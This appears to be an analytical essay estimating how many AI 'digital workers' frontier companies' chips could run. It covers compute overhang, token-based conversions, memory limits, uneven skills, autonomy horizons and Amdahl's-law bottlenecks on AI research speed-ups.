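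Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times the path's value for that month. That is more than the path reaches even at the end of 2026, so training compute is ahead of Steinhardt's forecast even if no one has trained a larger model since. If the 4.6-fold trend continues from Grok 4, the largest runs will pass 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2027, three years early, and 2 × 10²⁹ in mid-2029.

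The overhang is ahead by less than compute is, because an eightfold lead in compute gives only 2.8 times as many years if training is compute-optimal. With compute-optimal training, Grok 4 would have trained on 41 trillion tokens and have an overhang of about 470,000 years. If half of its compute went into reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggested, the overhang would be about 660,000 years. The largest datasets that developers of open-weight models have disclosed, at 33 to 36 trillion tokens, give roughly 400,000 years for pretraining alone. All of these figures are already at or above the lower end of Steinhardt's range for 2030.

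Cotra and Davidson also underestimated the pace of progress, but mostly because they expected algorithms to improve too slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares their assumptions with data from Epoch AI. They expected effective compute, which combines physical compute with better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Faster algorithmic progress brings human-level AI closer without adding to the compute that could run it. If human-level AI takes a smaller training run than they expected, the overhang will be smaller too.

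They also left out the growing length of training runs. If a company trains a compute-optimal model for three times as long on the same chips, the overhang in years is 1.7 times as large. But the model is also 1.7 times as large, so the chips can run fewer copies of it at once.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027. A million instances at ten times human speed would do 3.3 million years of human work in four months. A compute-optimal run with that overhang takes 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend reaches around the start of 2028. Reaching several million instances, or higher speeds, would take longer unless reinforcement learning or overtraining made up a large part of the run.

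### Other demands on the same chips

A company that has just trained a model may have better uses for its chips than running more copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company that uses its training chips to run AI researchers has nowhere to train its next model. The magazine guesses, very roughly, that companies use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. Chips for AI researchers would have to come from one of these uses, most likely the experiments the researchers are supposed to run. The magazine argues that it would make sense to run no copies if the AI's ideas were no better than those of the best human researcher.

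The objection is right that the overhang isn't spare capacity, but it leaves out one reason the estimate is too low. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a company can have many more chips than one run uses. Steinhardt thought an organisation with a strong enough reason could also buy or rent more compute, and so run about ten times as many copies as the training compute implies.

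The claim that a company should run no copies also assumes that AI researchers contribute nothing except ideas for experiments. Davidson, who considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to a rapid speed-up, thinks AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. They could find bugs before a run starts, watch the results as they come in and stop the run once it has answered the question. Some copies would then be worth the chips they used, even if their ideas were only as good as a human researcher's.

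## From a company's running hardware to a number of workers

Forecasters can also start from the chips a company uses to run its models and estimate how many digital workers those chips could support. One digital worker is enough running AI to match one person's output on tasks the AI can do. The estimate depends on the number of tokens the chips process in a day and the number of tokens equivalent to a person's working day. The second number is much harder to estimate.

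### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI first worked out how many tokens GPT-5 could process in a day.

1. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models.
2. Those chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. This is roughly 12% of the peak speed of H100s at 8-bit precision, within the 5–30% that Epoch AI considered plausible for inference.
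3. GPT-5 probably has 50–300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100–600 billion FLOP. The chips could then process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens processed per day from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, a figure extrapolated from 2.6 billion in June 2025. At an assumed average of 4,000 tokens each, that comes to 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for developers who use the model in their own software gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed around 35 trillion a day at the time, so the estimate is at least plausible.

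A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work would take 0.8–8 million tokens, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2.4–24 million people.

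Epoch AI's figure of 7 million combines the two conversions because the right one depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would think through, but it may need a lot of trial and error to fix a program.

### Why the conversions disagree

Some forecasters divide a company's compute by a guess at the computing speed of the human brain, commonly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, instead of counting tokens. For OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day, this gives only about 100,000 workers.

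| Conversion | One worker's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on software tasks | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Speed of the brain | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 100,000 |

The first two rows differ only in how many tokens make up a day's work. The brain-based count is about 700 times lower than the first row, mostly because it is based on much more compute per worker. Using 10²⁵ FLOP to process 19 trillion tokens works out to about 500 billion FLOP per token. At the human thinking speed of 8.3 tokens a second, GPT-5 therefore needs about 4.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second, 230 times less than the brain is assumed to use. The remaining factor of three comes from running the brain-based worker for 24 hours a day and the others for eight.

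The brain-based count is about 70 times lower than the combined estimate of 7 million (Epoch AI gives 500 times, which doesn't match its own figures). It is a poor guide to existing models, since anyone can estimate how much compute they need to run. It may be more useful for a future system that can do everything a person can, because nobody knows how large such a system would need to be.

### The same sum with a larger fleet

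OpenAI's fleet has grown a lot since that estimate. The table keeps Epoch AI's other inputs and changes only the number of chips running models. Epoch AI put the fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about half of that year's compute going to inference. The last row assumes that tripling the compute budget in 2026 also triples the average fleet, from 0.9 million to 2.7 million, and that the split stays even.

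| OpenAI's fleet | H100-equivalents running models | At thinking speed | At GPT-5's token use | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 estimate | 0.48 million | 80 million | 2.4–24 million | 7 million |
| End of 2025 | 0.87 million | 140 million | 4.3–43 million | 13 million |
| Average for 2026 | 1.35 million | 220 million | 7–67 million | 20 million |

If OpenAI used only a third of its compute for inference in 2026, as Anthropic did early in the year, the last figure would fall to 13 million. Newer models may also need more compute per token than GPT-5, which would lower the count in proportion.

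Better data on chips would hardly narrow the range for the number of digital workers. That range spans a factor of 750, while the 90% range for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 spans less than a factor of two. Most of the uncertainty about the number of workers comes from the conversion to human work and from the size and efficiency of the model.

Even 20 million digital workers would be a small addition to the world's workforce of billions. But Epoch AI estimates that frontier AI companies had only about 10,000 employees in 2025, and not all of them were researchers. If the 20 million digital workers could do AI research, they could therefore have a large effect on it even if they had little effect on the wider economy.

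### Counts for later years

For future models, forecasters also have to guess how much compute each token will take. The table shows how much this guess affects the number of workers for a company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days and then runs it on the same chips. The counts assume people who think without pause at 500 tokens a minute, so tripling them gives the equivalent number of people working eight hours a day.

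| Assumption | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Training compute would run the model for 900 billion tokens, as with GPT-3 | 12,500 |
| Each worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, like the brain | 23 million |
| The model is compute-optimal | 34 million |
| Each token takes 500 billion FLOP, as with GPT-5 | 5.6 billion |

The first assumption is too pessimistic, because developers now train on far more text than OpenAI used for GPT-3. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an assumption like the last one. He expected the cost per token to stay roughly flat, since GPT-4 had become cheaper to use than GPT-3 was at its release. But using 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP for ordinary training of a model as small as GPT-5 would require about 130,000 trillion tokens, over 400 times the effective stock of human text. The company would have to put most of the compute into reinforcement learning, or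 train a much larger model and distill it.

Another approach starts from the measured output of chips. By one estimate, an H100 running GPT-4 can generate about 256 tokens a second. If a 2030 model has 100 times as many parameters and output falls in proportion, each H100-equivalent would generate 2.56 tokens a second. A company with 102 million of them could then match 31 million people. Future chips might use their memory better, which could raise that to about 100 million people.

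The estimated number of workers can vary by a further factor of eight depending on how fast a person is assumed to think. Aschenbrenner used 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue, while Davidson has used ten words a second, or 800 tokens a minute.

### Memory and the price of speed

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. One reading can serve many copies of the model at once, but the chip also has to read each copy's context, the stored record of the text that copy is working with. Reading from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. The number of copies a fleet can run therefore depends on how much memory it has and on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chips can read that memory.

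Dean worked through an example for AI 2027, using a hypothetical chip with 100 times the computing speed of an H100, 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at 4-bit precision. After some memory is set aside for other purposes, 11 terabytes remain for context, enough for 440 copies with an average of 20,000 tokens each. Each step reads the model and the context, 16 terabytes in total, so the chip completes 45 steps a second and each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

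The company could instead spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. The chips then read 5.3 terabytes per step at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. For 1,000 chips, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many slow copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
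| Few fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

A 30-fold gain in speed thus cuts total output about 15-fold. Under Steinhardt's rule, each copy runs k² times faster for a k-fold loss of output, so a 30-fold gain would cut output only 5.5-fold. Current prices are closer to Dean's example. As thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's customers can run Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. Steinhardt's rule would put the cost at about 1.6 times the normal level, and a curve through Dean's two arrangements would put it at about 2.1 times. Prices include a profit margin, so this is only a rough check.

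Dean expects the leading company to choose something in between. In early 2027, it would use 6% of its compute to run 300,000 copies for its own research, at 230 tokens a second each. By the end of the year, it would run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. That is fewer copies than Epoch AI's millions, but each does the work of many people. If a person thinks at 500 tokens a minute, the early-2027 copies would match about 8 million people thinking without pause, or 25 million working eight-hour days. The late-2027 copies would match 31 million and 93 million.

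The early-2027 figure is probably too high, because Dean's calculation accounts for memory but not arithmetic. If the 10-trillion-parameter model were dense, 300,000 copies at that speed would need 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. That is 86% of what the chips could do at 4-bit precision, assuming their speed doubles each time precision halves. At the 5–30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for inference, the chips could process between a seventeenth and a third as many tokens. A sparse model would ease the problem. So would the 2-trillion-parameter model that Dean expects by late 2027, which would need about 26% of the chips' peak.

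Long contexts would reduce the count too. If each copy's context held 200,000 tokens instead of 20,000, it would take ten times as much memory, and the chip in the first arrangement could hold 44 copies rather than 440. Agents that work on long projects tend to build up long histories, so a fleet may run far fewer agents than chatbots unless developers find ways to compress the context.

### Uneven skills

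A company can turn these tokens into useful work only where its models have the right abilities. Steinhardt named three obstacles to using a digital workforce: uneven skills, costly experiments and limited autonomy. He expected models in 2030 to be better than people at coding, hacking and mathematics but worse at some things people find easy.

Models already have this kind of profile. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that, from a single request, the model turned a tiny keyboard into a games console and wrote six games that worked on the first try. The article says the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but has important gaps.

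Those gaps matter in ordinary jobs. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) found that none of six models, some newer and some older, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Even the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results fell short, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model can do a person's job.

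The Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index started and that, less than eight months later, Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%.

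This is rapid progress, but it still leaves people with most of the work. If AI did 16% of all such projects, the same number of freelancers could support only about 19% more projects in total, however many digital workers a company had. This assumes that every project takes the same amount of work and that clients want the same mix as before.

Work that requires judgement is also harder to improve by training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and less well for tasks such as choosing a new research direction. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers might use, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline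 above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

### Limited autonomy

A year of human work includes noticing mistakes and changing plans. In 2023, models tended to get stuck after a few thousand tokens. Steinhardt guessed that by 2030 they would do several days' worth of human work before needing a person to reset or redirect them.

METR measures a model's autonomy by its "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time human experts need, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Among recent models, the time horizon has doubled about every four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. It also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder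 of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the strongest models at 30–40 hours.

METR's update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

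Companies' own records show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run models.

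Naam calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates he compares these with are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Real work also has vaguer goals than benchmark tasks. The task length also depends on the success rate chosen, since the same agents at OpenAI succeed almost half the time on tasks of several hours.

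Whether a 46% success rate is good enough depends on who checks the work. Suppose a digital worker succeeds at 46% of three-hour tasks, failures are independent, and a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt. Each success then takes about 2.2 attempts and 22 minutes of checking, so one person can supervise about eight digital workers' output. Ten thousand employees could supervise about 80,000, or about 1% of the 7 million that the chips could run. Automatic checks would remove this limit for some tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index, AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the success rate that human evaluators did.

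Models can also assist people rather than work alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, but it illustrates another weakness of worker counts. They can miss the gain when a better model makes each hour more productive without processing more tokens.

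### Work that can't be divided

Doubling the number of workers rarely doubles the speed of a project, because some steps have to wait for others. A standard formula from computer science, known as Amdahl's law, describes the limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of workers. If 95% of a project can be divided among 7 million workers, that part takes almost no time, but the other 5% takes as long as before. The project finishes 20 times faster, and adding more workers makes practically no difference.

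This is why a company might give up output for speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, it could replace the 7 million workers with 56,000 that each think 25 times faster. Total output would fall to a fifth of its previous level, but the project would finish about 500 times as fast as one person could finish it, because the undivided part would also go 25 times faster. Dean expects companies to shift towards fewer, faster copies in 2028 for a similar reason.

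Companies' experience so far suggests that returns to more AI labour diminish quickly. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In Epoch AI's 2025 example, GPT-5 did an hour of software work for $1 to $10, so $2,400 a day would have paid for 30 to 300 digital workers. Newer models cost different amounts and do harder tasks, so this comparison is very rough. Still, no one has reported research going close to 30 times faster.

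The best outside estimate of how much AI R&D has sped up is for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on confidential evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the public version. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times, and it attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. By Amdahl's law, a twofold speed-up from a very large number of workers would mean that half of the work still goes at its old pace.

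### Compute for experiments

Some of the work that doesn't speed up is waiting for experiments. In the example above, suppose a fifth of the undivided work is an experiment that takes a fixed time. Running each worker 25 times faster would then speed up the project 86-fold instead of 500-fold, and the speedup could not exceed 100-fold however fast the workers think.

Experiments also need the same chips as the workers. The five frontier labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If half went to research, their roughly 10,000 employees would have had about 300 each. If OpenAI put 7 million digital workers on research and divided its research chips among them, each would have about an eighth of an H100. Most would have nothing to test their ideas on, and moving chips from experiments to more workers would make the shortage worse. Dean's forecast therefore keeps the share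 for AI researchers at 6%.

When OpenAI researchers were asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. If a team's output were proportional to its compute, the agents would be raising output by about 43%. Output probably rises less than proportionally, so the gain is probably smaller. In answer to a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff.

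Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a disagreement about whether AI progress can speed up without new chips. According to *AI 2027*, about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so ten times faster algorithmic progress would make overall progress about five times faster even with no new chips. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms takes experiments too. AI researchers might need fewer experiments or design more efficient ones, but only if they were already better than human researchers, so this couldn't explain how AI got to that level.

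METR's assessment supports AI 2027 for now. It found no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would significantly hold back Anthropic over the next 12 months. METR is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. A company that runs millions of independent AI researchers would need far more experiments than one whose employees still choose what to test, so METR's finding is weak evidence about whether such a company would run short of compute.
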